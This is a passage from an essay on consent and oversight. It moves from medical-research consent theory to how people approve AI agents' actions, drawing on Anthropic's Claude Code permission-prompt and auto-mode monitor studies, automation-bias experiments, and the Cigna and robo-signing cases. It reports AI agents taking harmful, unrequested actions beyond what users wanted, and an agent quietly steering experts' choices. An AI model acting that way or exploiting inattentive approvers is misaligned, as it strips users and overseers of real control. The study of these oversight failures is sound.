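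- Their arrival ends the threat, and the bank can then cancel any transfer it has not yet sent.
- Without the hold, the money is gone in five minutes.

Out of 100 coerced approvals, the police arrive in time for about 13 without the hold (50 × 0.264) and about 40 with it (50 × 0.808), so the hold prevents about 27 more thefts. But those 100 are among ten million approvals, so the bank delays roughly 370,000 payments for each extra theft it prevents. If an hour's delay causes serious harm for one honest payment in 10,000, such as a deposit that a hospital requires before an operation, the hold causes about 37 cases of serious harm for each extra theft it prevents.

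That is a poor trade-off, but the bank can improve it by choosing which payments to hold. Suppose it delays only large transfers to new accounts, which make up 1% of all payments and include all the coerced ones. It would then prevent the same number of thefts, while delaying about 3,700 payments and causing roughly a third of an emergency per theft prevented.

These numbers are invented, except for the police response times, and some of the assumptions are generous. The police may not be able to find a man who makes his threat by telephone, and an hour's wait gives him longer to hurt someone. But the calculation leaves out people who never attempt the crime because they know about the hold.

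An exception for emergencies would help honest customers, but a coercer could demand that the controller claim one. She could tell the bank that a payment is urgent just as convincingly with him on the line. The exception would have to require something he can't easily force her to provide, such as a visit to a branch where an employee speaks to her alone and she can ask for help. But a visit would be slow, and it wouldn't help someone who needs to pay a hospital at three in the morning.

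## How much must a person understand for an approval to count?

The controller's approval can fail even if nobody threatens her. She might approve the deposit on a building because she mistakes it for the quarterly tax payment. Whether that approval counts depends on how much she had to understand. Philosophers have debated this mainly in the context of medical research, because patients often misunderstand the clinical trials they join.

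### What patients understand about their trials

*Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) reports the results of a survey of American cancer patients in trials, published by Joffe and colleagues in 2001. Twenty-nine percent wrongly believed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best one for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not identify that the trial carried additional risks compared with standard treatment.

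Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) studied consent to biobanks, which store people's tissue and health data for later research. An expert panel first agreed on the facts people must understand to give valid consent. A third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after reviewing the information and retaking a test on it.

These are single studies, and understanding varies a good deal from one trial to another. But one common mistake is called the "therapeutic misconception". Patients who have it think their doctors are choosing procedures for their personal benefit, when the procedures follow a fixed research plan.

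International guidelines imply that such patients have not given valid consent. One set requires researchers to disclose 26 items of information to every participant and to make sure the participant has adequately understood them. On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, researchers must disclose such facts because consent is valid only if the participant understands them.

If the standard view is right, researchers in many respected trials have experimented on people without their valid consent. That would be a serious wrong and a reason to halt trials now under way, yet hardly anyone has called for halting them. Either much accepted research is unethical, or the standard view is too demanding.

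The lack of protest doesn't show that the research is acceptable, because the people best placed to protest often depend on the research. Many experts on the biobank panel changed their minds when they saw the test results. For several facts that the panel had called necessary, over 30% of its members were now unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them. Perhaps the experts were avoiding an inconvenient conclusion, or their list of necessary facts had been too long. To tell which, we need to know why consent requires understanding at all.

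### Consent as an autonomous authorization

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp give the best-known answer, that informed consent is an autonomous authorization. A person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is not under someone else's control. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, so they require only that her action be substantially autonomous.

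A person needs to understand the facts that would incline her to say yes or no, and she and the professional must share an understanding of what she is authorizing. Nobody necessarily has to tell her these facts. A surgeon who needs an operation she performs every week could authorize it without an explanation.

This view is attractive because consent is supposed to give people control over what happens to them, and someone who badly misunderstands a proposal has little control over it. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* treats autonomous authorization as the meaning of "informed consent."

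It is hard to say which facts a person must understand. Millum and Bromwich imagine a cancer patient, Miguel, who agrees to an experimental injection. Beards make him extremely anxious, and he would have refused if he had known that the lead researcher had one. His doctor knew about the beard but not that it mattered to Miguel. Miguel missed a decisive fact, yet his consent seems valid. A defender of Faden and Beauchamp could reply that consent requires only substantial understanding, not complete understanding. But the defender then needs a way to decide which gaps are harmless without asking whether the missing facts would have changed the person's mind.

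### A fair chance to understand

Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, judge consent by whether the people involved treated each other fairly, and reject the idea that it is valid only if it is an autonomous authorization. PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a post by the director of an American research ethics association, describes the two cases Miller and Wertheimer use to support this view.

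In one trial, researchers randomly assign depressed patients to one of two standard treatments, which they expect to be about equally good. The researchers explain this clearly, but some patients still believe that a doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think these patients gave valid consent, because they agreed freely after a proper explanation and the trial is a reasonable deal for them. On this view, turning them away would be disrespectful and wouldn't protect them from anything.

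In the other trial, some patients get a new drug and others get a placebo. A patient with the same false belief doesn't realize that she may get no active treatment, and Miller and Wertheimer think her consent is invalid. In their view, how much a person must understand to consent depends on how much she could lose. The effort researchers must make to check her understanding also depends on this, because requiring elaborate tests for a harmless study would be unfair to the researchers.

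The director of PRIM&R objects that people should always know they are research subjects, however small the risk. This seems right for patients who would mind serving someone else's project even if it did them no harm. Miller and Wertheimer can allow for such patients because their account requires the decision to fit the person's own preferences and values, but a researcher may not know which patients would mind.

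Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, describes Ellen, a patient who has every chance to learn about a routine procedure but doesn't want to. Suppose a woman takes the same attitude to joining a trial, and the researcher knows it. If the researcher should not enrol her, Faden and Beauchamp can easily explain why, since she has not made an informed decision. This is harder to explain on the fairness view, because she had a fair chance to learn. Jansen concludes that medical care and medical research need different models of consent.

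In 2003, Gopal Sreenivasan proposed another way to lower the standard. He argued that people need to understand a trial in order to protect their interests, so if the trial is good for them anyway, they can validly agree to it without understanding its risks and benefits. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that this argument applies to almost no trials. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that carry risks and help only the research. In the few studies that add nothing, patients who think their care is designed for their benefit are correct, so they have no misconception to excuse.

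This objection is weaker against Miller and Wertheimer's argument, because they can accept that a trial carries a small extra risk and still think it fair to enrol someone who has misunderstood it.

### Three things to understand

Millum and Bromwich think that a person needs to know only three things for her consent to be valid:

1. that her answer will count as consent;
2. how to say yes or no, for instance by signing a form;
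3. what the other person is asking her to allow.

This list comes from asking what makes a "yes" count as consent to one thing rather than another. Suppose a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, and the patient mishears this as a question about the traffic. If he says yes, he has not consented to anything. But he can consent to a blood test without knowing its risks, just as a person can lend her car for an hour without asking why the borrower needs it.

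The third condition is harder than it looks because every action has many descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people consent to an action "under a certain description". The controller may approve a transfer as a payment to a supplier, but the same transfer is also a payment of 2.4 million dollars to a particular account number. If a fraudster has changed the supplier's bank details, it is also a payment to an impostor.

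Millum and Bromwich decide which description matters by looking at what consent does. It changes what one person may do to another, so both must understand that change in the same way. They test this on a patient, Vincent, whose doctor asks to put a needle in his arm to take a sample of muscle. The doctor means a wide biopsy needle, but Vincent is imagining the thin kind used for blood tests and would refuse if he knew how wide the doctor's needle was.

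Whether Vincent has consented depends on what he thought the doctor meant by "needle." If he thought it meant any medical needle, he has agreed to the biopsy needle, even if it surprises him. If he thought it meant only the thin kind, while the doctor meant only the wide one, they have failed to communicate and he has not agreed to anything.

The same reasoning applies to the payment to the impostor. The bank is asking the controller to approve a payment to whoever holds the account with the given number. If she understands the request that way, she has approved the payment, although she is wrong about who the holder is. If she understands it as a request to pay the supplier, she and the bank have misunderstood each other, and she has not approved this transfer. The bank could reduce the confusion by checking who holds the account and showing her the name.

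Three conditions may seem too few in cases like Billy's, which Millum and Bromwich discuss. Billy is about to join a trial of a brain implant. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window and barely skims the form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, so he may well meet all three conditions. Millum and Bromwich agree that it would be wrong to enrol him, but they attribute this to a further duty doctors have to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

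The two explanations imply different wrongs, although a critic could say that this brings the old requirement back under another name. If Billy's consent is invalid, the surgeons violate his right over his own body, whereas if it is valid, they fail to take proper care of him. Similarly, a company that never validly approved a payment can say that its money was taken without permission, but one that approved it after poor advice can complain only about the advice.

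### Hidden facts and unknown facts

Even if so little understanding is enough, researchers still have to tell people a lot. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, explain why with two versions of a drug trial. In both, the drug has a risk that the researcher does not mention. In one version nobody has discovered the risk yet, while in the other she knows about it and keeps quiet.

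The participant's consent seems valid in the first version and invalid in the second. Yet he understands the same facts in both, so his understanding can't explain the difference. Bromwich and Millum argue that a researcher who hides a relevant fact takes control of the participant's decision by choosing what he gets to consider. This makes his consent less than fully voluntary, much as a threat would.

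A person seeking approval can withhold important information with good intentions. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly their bodies would reject the cells. They told the patients only that the injection was a skin test for immunity. They left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would cause needless anxiety, but that worry suggests they knew the word might lead patients to refuse.

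Bromwich and Millum contrast these patients with Dawn, who signs up for a low-risk asthma study. Her consent form is clear, but she gets bored after two minutes and goes back to watching television. She may know very little about the study, but her consent may still be valid because nobody has kept anything from her.

Disclosure and understanding are therefore separate requirements. Millum and Bromwich argue that the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Leaving out such a fact can deceive the other person because they expect to be told. For example, up to a third of people get a headache after a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back to collect fluid. Patients expect doctors to mention common side effects, so if a doctor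 doesn't mention the headache, they will assume there is little risk of one.

People also need information in a form they can use. If a researcher explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns as much as if she had said nothing.

The same distinction applies to payments. Suppose the controller pays a supplier in advance, and the supplier goes bankrupt the next day. If nobody saw this coming, the company has made a valid payment and had bad luck. But if the supplier's director knew the business was about to close and told her it was healthy, he can't use her approval to justify keeping the money, even though she believed the same thing in both cases.

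This account helps less when the liar is not the party asking for approval. The fraudster who changed the bank details can't claim that the company consented to pay him. But the bank hid nothing, so his lie alone doesn't make the approval invalid toward the bank. The same distinction between the wrongdoer and the bank arose when the man outside the school threatened the controller. If the deceived controller's approval is also invalid toward the bank, it must be because she misunderstood what she was approving.

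An AI agent that drafts an approval request also decides what the approver sees. It might leave out a record that the supplier's bank details changed last week. Software may not be able to wrong somebody by withholding a fact, but a company that built the agent to leave out awkward details would be in much the same position as the Brooklyn researchers.

### Being well enough placed to decide

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, thinks each of these views is partly right. He agrees that consent is invalid if it results from the other party's failure to disclose something, but he doesn't think control is always the reason. A researcher might omit the information sheets because she believes nobody reads them. She has failed in a duty to help people decide, even though she isn't trying to control anyone. If someone agrees because of that failure, she can't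 rely on his consent.

A person who turns down this help can still give valid consent. Most people tick a box to say they have read the terms and conditions when they haven't, and Dougherty thinks they take responsibility for their ignorance if the terms are of reasonable length. Someone who tries and fails to understand a risk can also accept it. She doesn't need to know the exact side effects of an operation, as long as she knows roughly how likely they are and how bad they could be.

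Dougherty thinks there are limits to this, and illustrates them with a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis. If the medic waits for engineers, they can free the refugee safely, but there is a 10% chance the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. The two share no language. The medic gestures that he could move the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

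The medic has explained as much as he can, and the refugee understands the basic action. That seems to be enough for valid consent on Millum and Bromwich's conditions. Dougherty disagrees, because the refugee knows neither the main risk nor the alternatives. The medic must therefore do what is best for the refugee, as he would for someone unconscious. Dougherty seems right, because it would be strange to tell the refugee afterwards that he had accepted an even chance of paralysis.

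Dougherty is less sure that people must always understand the basic nature of what they agree to. Someone can apparently agree to a surprise without knowing what it is. But if the surprise is a punch, she can fairly say she never agreed to that. So perhaps, when she agreed, she did understand roughly what kinds of thing the surprise might be.

On this view, whether a confused participant's consent is valid depends on what she doesn't know. A cancer patient can validly consent without knowing who funds her trial, but probably not without knowing that the trial adds a serious risk, even if she knows which injections she will get. This seems the most plausible way out of the original dilemma. The standard view asks too much, since people can validly agree to treatments whose risks nobody knows. But the survey of cancer patients remains worrying, because the extra risk of joining a trial may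 be the most important thing for a patient to know.

### What each view says about the wire transfer

None of these philosophers discusses a company's wire transfers, but their views can be extended to the controller's mistakes:

| What happens | Faden and Beauchamp | Miller and Wertheimer | Millum and Bromwich | Dougherty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen names the seller of the building, but she skims it and thinks she is paying tax | Invalid | Doubtful: she had a fair chance, but such a large sum calls for a check | Invalid: she doesn't know whom she is paying | Probably invalid |
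| The screen shows only an account number, and she thinks she is paying tax | Invalid | Invalid: she had no fair chance | Invalid, unless she meant to pay whoever held the account | Invalid: the screen gave her too little help |
| She knows the payee and amount, but has not grasped that the company may lose the deposit | Invalid if this would have changed her mind | Depends on how large the risk is | Valid if nobody hid the risk | Probably invalid if the risk is large |

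The views differ least on the screen that shows only a number, so a company can improve its screens without first settling the philosophical dispute.

They disagree more about the controller who skims a clear screen. For Miller and Wertheimer, it matters that the bank showed her the payment clearly. For Millum and Bromwich, a clear screen isn't enough if she still believes she is paying someone else. Miller and Wertheimer's view is easier on the bank, which can check what it put on the screen but not what she understood. A clear screen may excuse the bank, but it doesn't show that the company agreed to the payment.

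The last row matters most for AI agents. A programmer may know that she is letting an agent "clean up the old database" without realizing that the database holds the only copy of the customer records. Millum and Bromwich could say that her approval of the deletion was valid, as long as nobody hid that fact from her. Dougherty could say that she knew too little for her approval to be valid.

### Approving a whole class of actions

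So far, the controller has approved one transfer at a time. With an open mandate, described earlier, a shopper approves a range of purchases before her agent has found any of them. Broad consent in medicine is a close parallel. Specific consent covers a particular study or treatment, but since 2018, American federal rules have let people who donate blood in one trial authorize its use in future ones without being asked again each time.

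A shopper who tells her agent to buy either of two pairs of shoes can't know which pair it will buy, but her consent can still be valid. In one of Dougherty's examples, a patient thinks he is about to have a camera put down his throat, while the nurse says it will be a biopsy. He tells her he is happy with either. Although he still expects the camera, he has validly agreed to the biopsy, because he can picture it and has said yes to it. Similarly, the shopper has agreed to the purchase of whichever pair the agent chooses.

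Problems start when the written limits are wider than what she had in mind. Suppose her mandate allows "running shoes under 150 dollars", and the agent buys a pair in a child's size because they are the cheapest. The purchase will pass the software's check of the limits. But she was thinking of shoes she could wear, just as the person who agreed to a surprise was not thinking of a punch. If the agent's maker should have realized this, the maker can't fairly say she agreed to the purchase.

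Dougherty's point about unknown side effects also suggests which mandates are safe to sign. With a limit of 150 dollars, the shopper knows the most she can lose, so she can accept that risk without knowing what will go wrong. An instruction to "delete any files I don't need" sets no such limit, and the user can't take responsibility for a risk if she has no idea how large it is.

The case for broad consent in research only partly applies to agents. A new study on blood that a donor has already given doesn't require drawing more, and an ethics committee may review the study. But each purchase an agent makes costs the shopper money, and usually nobody independent reviews it. The two situations are most alike when the purchase is small and the shopper can return it.

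Bioethicists are much more suspicious of an arrangement in which a patient lets her doctor do whatever the doctor thinks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such an arrangement is easier to accept if the patient can take back control whenever she likes, and that some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial, may be impossible to give up. A shopper should likewise be able to cancel an open mandate at any time. Cancelling won't undo what the agent has already bought, so for large or irreversible actions the right to cancel is a poor substitute for specific consent.

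### Does an overseer need to understand more?

The debate about consent mostly concerns people who decide for themselves. A shopper may choose not to read about the shoes she buys, because she is spending her own money and can't fairly complain if they fall apart. Dougherty's reasons for excusing chosen ignorance depend on the person deciding for herself. A doctor who approves a computer's suggested dose without reading the explanation may also have no right to complain, but the patient does, because the patient never chose to be ignorant.

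The controller is somewhere in between. She can't accept a risk on the company's behalf unless the company has given her that power. A company might sensibly let her approve bills under $500 at a glance, because careful checks would cost more than the occasional mistake. The company has then accepted the risk itself. It probably hasn't done so for a $2.4 million transfer that needs two approvers.

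An overseer therefore needs to understand more about the action than a person who consents for herself does. Millum and Bromwich's three conditions determine when someone has waived her own right, but a doctor checking a dose has no right of her own to waive. Her job is to notice if the dose is wrong, and she can't do that unless she knows what it is for, what harm it could do and what the alternatives are.

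An overseer also can't excuse herself by saying that nobody told her. Bromwich and Millum describe a researcher who fails to mention a risk because she hasn't kept up with the medical journals. Since she doesn't know about the risk, she doesn't control the participant's decision, and his consent may be valid. But she has failed in her professional duty to know. The overseer has the same kind of duty, and meeting it may take more than reading what appears on her screen.

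An overseer needs different knowledge from a patient, and also needs more knowledge to check a treatment than the patient needs to agree to it. A singer can validly agree to an anaesthetic for throat surgery without being able to spot a wrong dose, but the doctor needs that ability to check the dose properly. The overseer still can't replace the patient, because the singer has to think about what a hoarse voice would mean for her life, which the doctor doesn't have to consider when checking the dose.

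Another objection is that this standard may be impossible to meet. If few doctors can understand a complicated system's recommendations, few of their approvals will amount to real oversight. When patients misunderstood their trials, one solution was to require less understanding, partly because people are allowed to take risks with their own interests. That won't work here, because a doctor who can't tell a good dose from a bad one protects the patient no better under a lower standard.

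She also can't stay safe by refusing whatever she doesn't understand. As Bromwich points out, a patient who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but the doctor doesn't wrong him by not performing it. This is why ignorance can invalidate consent without invalidating a refusal. But an overseer's refusal affects someone else. If the doctor rejects a correct dose because she doesn't understand it, her patient may go without a drug he needs and has already agreed to take.

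## How often do people approve automated actions without checking them?

A person who could understand a request may still approve it without reading it. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to insert a request that a careful reader would refuse and count how many people approve it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has done this with more than a thousand people.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

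Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the programmer approves or refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review these prompts. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

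Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, which is 13.6%. Anthropic also put the same commands through "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews Claude's commands in place of the user. This automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

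| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that already uses the check might keep a human approver as well, to catch what the check misses. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, people caught six, or 5%. Of the 937 that it blocked, they caught 137, or 15%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Running a command only if both the person and the check allowed it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

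People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate didn't change. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval, though some of the drop could be because the testers who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who click quickly. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since about 83% of people approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

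### How far to trust the result

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as programmers do at work.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A tester who approves a command to delete a database may have correctly concluded that the database doesn't matter. Programmers probably catch more such commands on their own machines, although nobody knows how many more. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

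Real users also have an advantage over the testers because they know what they want. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed software change may not mean that Claude can overwrite the project's history. She is better placed to notice that than any automated check, but a tester on an invented task has few intentions of her own to compare the command with.

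The study covers only one kind of danger, a single plainly harmful command, so it is weak evidence about subtler errors, such as an invoice with a changed account number. It also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Overblocking doesn't seem to explain the check's success, because in the earlier article the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 commands from Anthropic's own employees.

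Anthropic has a commercial interest in the study, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It wants customers to be able to leave Claude working for hours. Willison (2026), a programmer, discusses the change in a blog post named after Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads.

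I think the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to reverse, at least for obvious dangers and ordinary users. But Anthropic's earlier article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action manually, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article gave 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, but careful users would also approve most prompts if their agent rarely did anything wrong.

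Suppose one user gets three bad requests in every hundred and refuses all three. Another gets twenty bad requests and refuses three of them. Both have an approval rate of 97%, although the first catches every bad request and the second catches 15%. In general,

share refused = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*,

where *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* is the share of bad requests that the user refuses, and *f* is the share of good requests that she refuses. A log of approvals gives only the left-hand side. The study with 1,053 testers is much more informative because the researchers planted a bad request themselves, so they could measure *c* directly.

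Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so many of them must be reading the plans. Plans may deserve rejection more often, since a user may prefer a different approach to a task but has nothing to disagree with in a command that lists the files in a folder. But since so few testers noticed a plainly dangerous command, it seems likely that people also read plans more carefully than prompts.

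Many users have stopped reviewing permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The settings show that these actions ran without review, but when a user clicks "approve" without looking, the record suggests that she checked.

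Anthropic also looked for real harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade each one. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode. If people followed Anthropic's advice and reviewed their riskiest work by hand, manual sessions would contain more of these actions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

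### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a way to measure it. Each person makes a judgment alone and then sees the machine's answer, and the researcher counts how often people abandon a correct judgment for a wrong answer. Simply counting accepted wrong answers would include mistakes that people would have made without the machine. In Anthropic's study, testers judged the dangerous command only after Claude had proposed it, so the results can't be used to separate automation bias from failure to recognize danger.

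In an experiment from the Wharton business school, half of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that people followed the wrong answers 80% of the time and that having the AI made them more confident. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the AI made people more accurate when it was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

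The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting them took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. At approval checkpoints, too, refusing often takes more work than approving. The approver can approve with one click, but to refuse she must work out what went wrong and perhaps do the task herself.

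These results may exaggerate what happens at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly. When researchers gave experts a task from their own jobs, they found much weaker automation bias or none. This is a reason to expect programmers to do better on their own projects than Anthropic's paid testers did.

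People can also trust a machine too little. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers could see an AI's estimate of whether a statement was true. They sometimes overruled it even when it was 95% confident, and did worse overall than the AI would have alone. Training approvers to be more suspicious could therefore make their decisions worse.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

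Much professional work has no single right answer, which makes undue reliance on a machine hard to measure. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem by choosing the agent's opinions at random.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, judged an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist analysed the data with Claude Code and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. They had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. For example, they could measure a farm's success by yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs.

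For each choice, a coin toss decided which answer the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for that answer. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, adds that the agent was instructed not to distort the data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other answer.

The specialists chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that side, so someone who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. We would see an 86% match if people followed the agent on 72% of the choices and decided independently on the rest. Participants who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

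The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The agent's opinion about the recommendation shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could be chance in a trial this small. But the earlier choices also affected the recommendation. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the coin tosses alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

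Afterwards, most participants remembered their choices accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A sensible written explanation is therefore poor evidence that the approver reached the decision herself.

The trial doesn't show that the specialists made mistakes, because both answers were defensible every time. They may have found the agent's arguments good, or thought the choice too unimportant to argue about. KIberblick points out another weakness, which is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering it before collecting any data would have better protected against picking a convenient analysis.

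The specialists may even have been wise to follow the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The AI users also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. Specialists who work with the agent are therefore probably the better choice for a competent analysis, but they provide very little independent check on its judgment because they agree with it 86% of the time, whichever side it takes.

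### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported on how the health insurer Cigna refused to pay for certain tests and treatments. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each test or treatment with a list of the conditions that justified it. If the patient's condition wasn't on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for rejection. Former employees said the doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

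Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

One of her rejections was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient, who was a doctor himself, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because the patient had no record of a deficiency before the test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so it would never learn of most mistakes like this.

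Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that PxDx was simple software for matching codes, and neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. Software that matches codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Cigna also said that the process covered about 50 cheap tests and procedures, was used only after patients had been treated, and automatically paid the vast majority of the claims it reviewed, and that rejections through PxDx made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

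Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarized their cases, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a rejection, and that they could work quickly because Cigna had already based the policies on medical research.

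Cigna's insurance documents promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system and signed the rejections. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

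At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' account was true, so he did not decide how long the doctors had spent. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, and held that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed it hadn't used the system on their claims. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed dates into 2027 for deciding whether the case could cover other patients.

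Even ordinary reviews at Cigna were quick. A follow-up ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' organization PNHP, reported that in early 2022 Cigna's internal dashboards allotted four minutes for deciding whether to authorize an expensive treatment in advance. Some doctors complained that this was too little time to do a good job. Four minutes is still 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, so a company can rush its approvers and still leave them time to do more than click.

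### Robo-signing

People can approve documents in bulk without checking them even when no sophisticated software is involved. After the American housing market collapsed in 2007 and 2008, mortgage companies went to court to foreclose on hundreds of thousands of homes. In many states they needed an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the debt. When homeowners' lawyers questioned some of the signers in 2010, a GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one per working minute, and that he had no personal knowledge of facts he had sworn to. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing". In 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

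The companies replied that most of the homeowners had stopped paying. That may well be true, but the courts had asked for affidavits to find the exceptions. A person who signs everything will catch none of the errors in the company's files, even if most of the files are correct. The affidavits looked normal, and the practice came to light only because lawyers questioned the signers under oath.

### Not reading, not understanding, and trusting the system

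Quick approvals with few refusals can have at least three causes. The approver may not be reading the requests. She may read them without understanding them. Or she may have good reason to think the system is nearly always right, and have decided that checking isn't worth her time.

A 2012 study of Android users shows why attention and comprehension need separate measurements. At the time, Android phones listed the permissions an app requested before the user installed it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley found that only 17% of participants paid attention to this list. They also asked 308 Android users three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% answered all three correctly. Most people would therefore have been poorly informed even if they had read every list.

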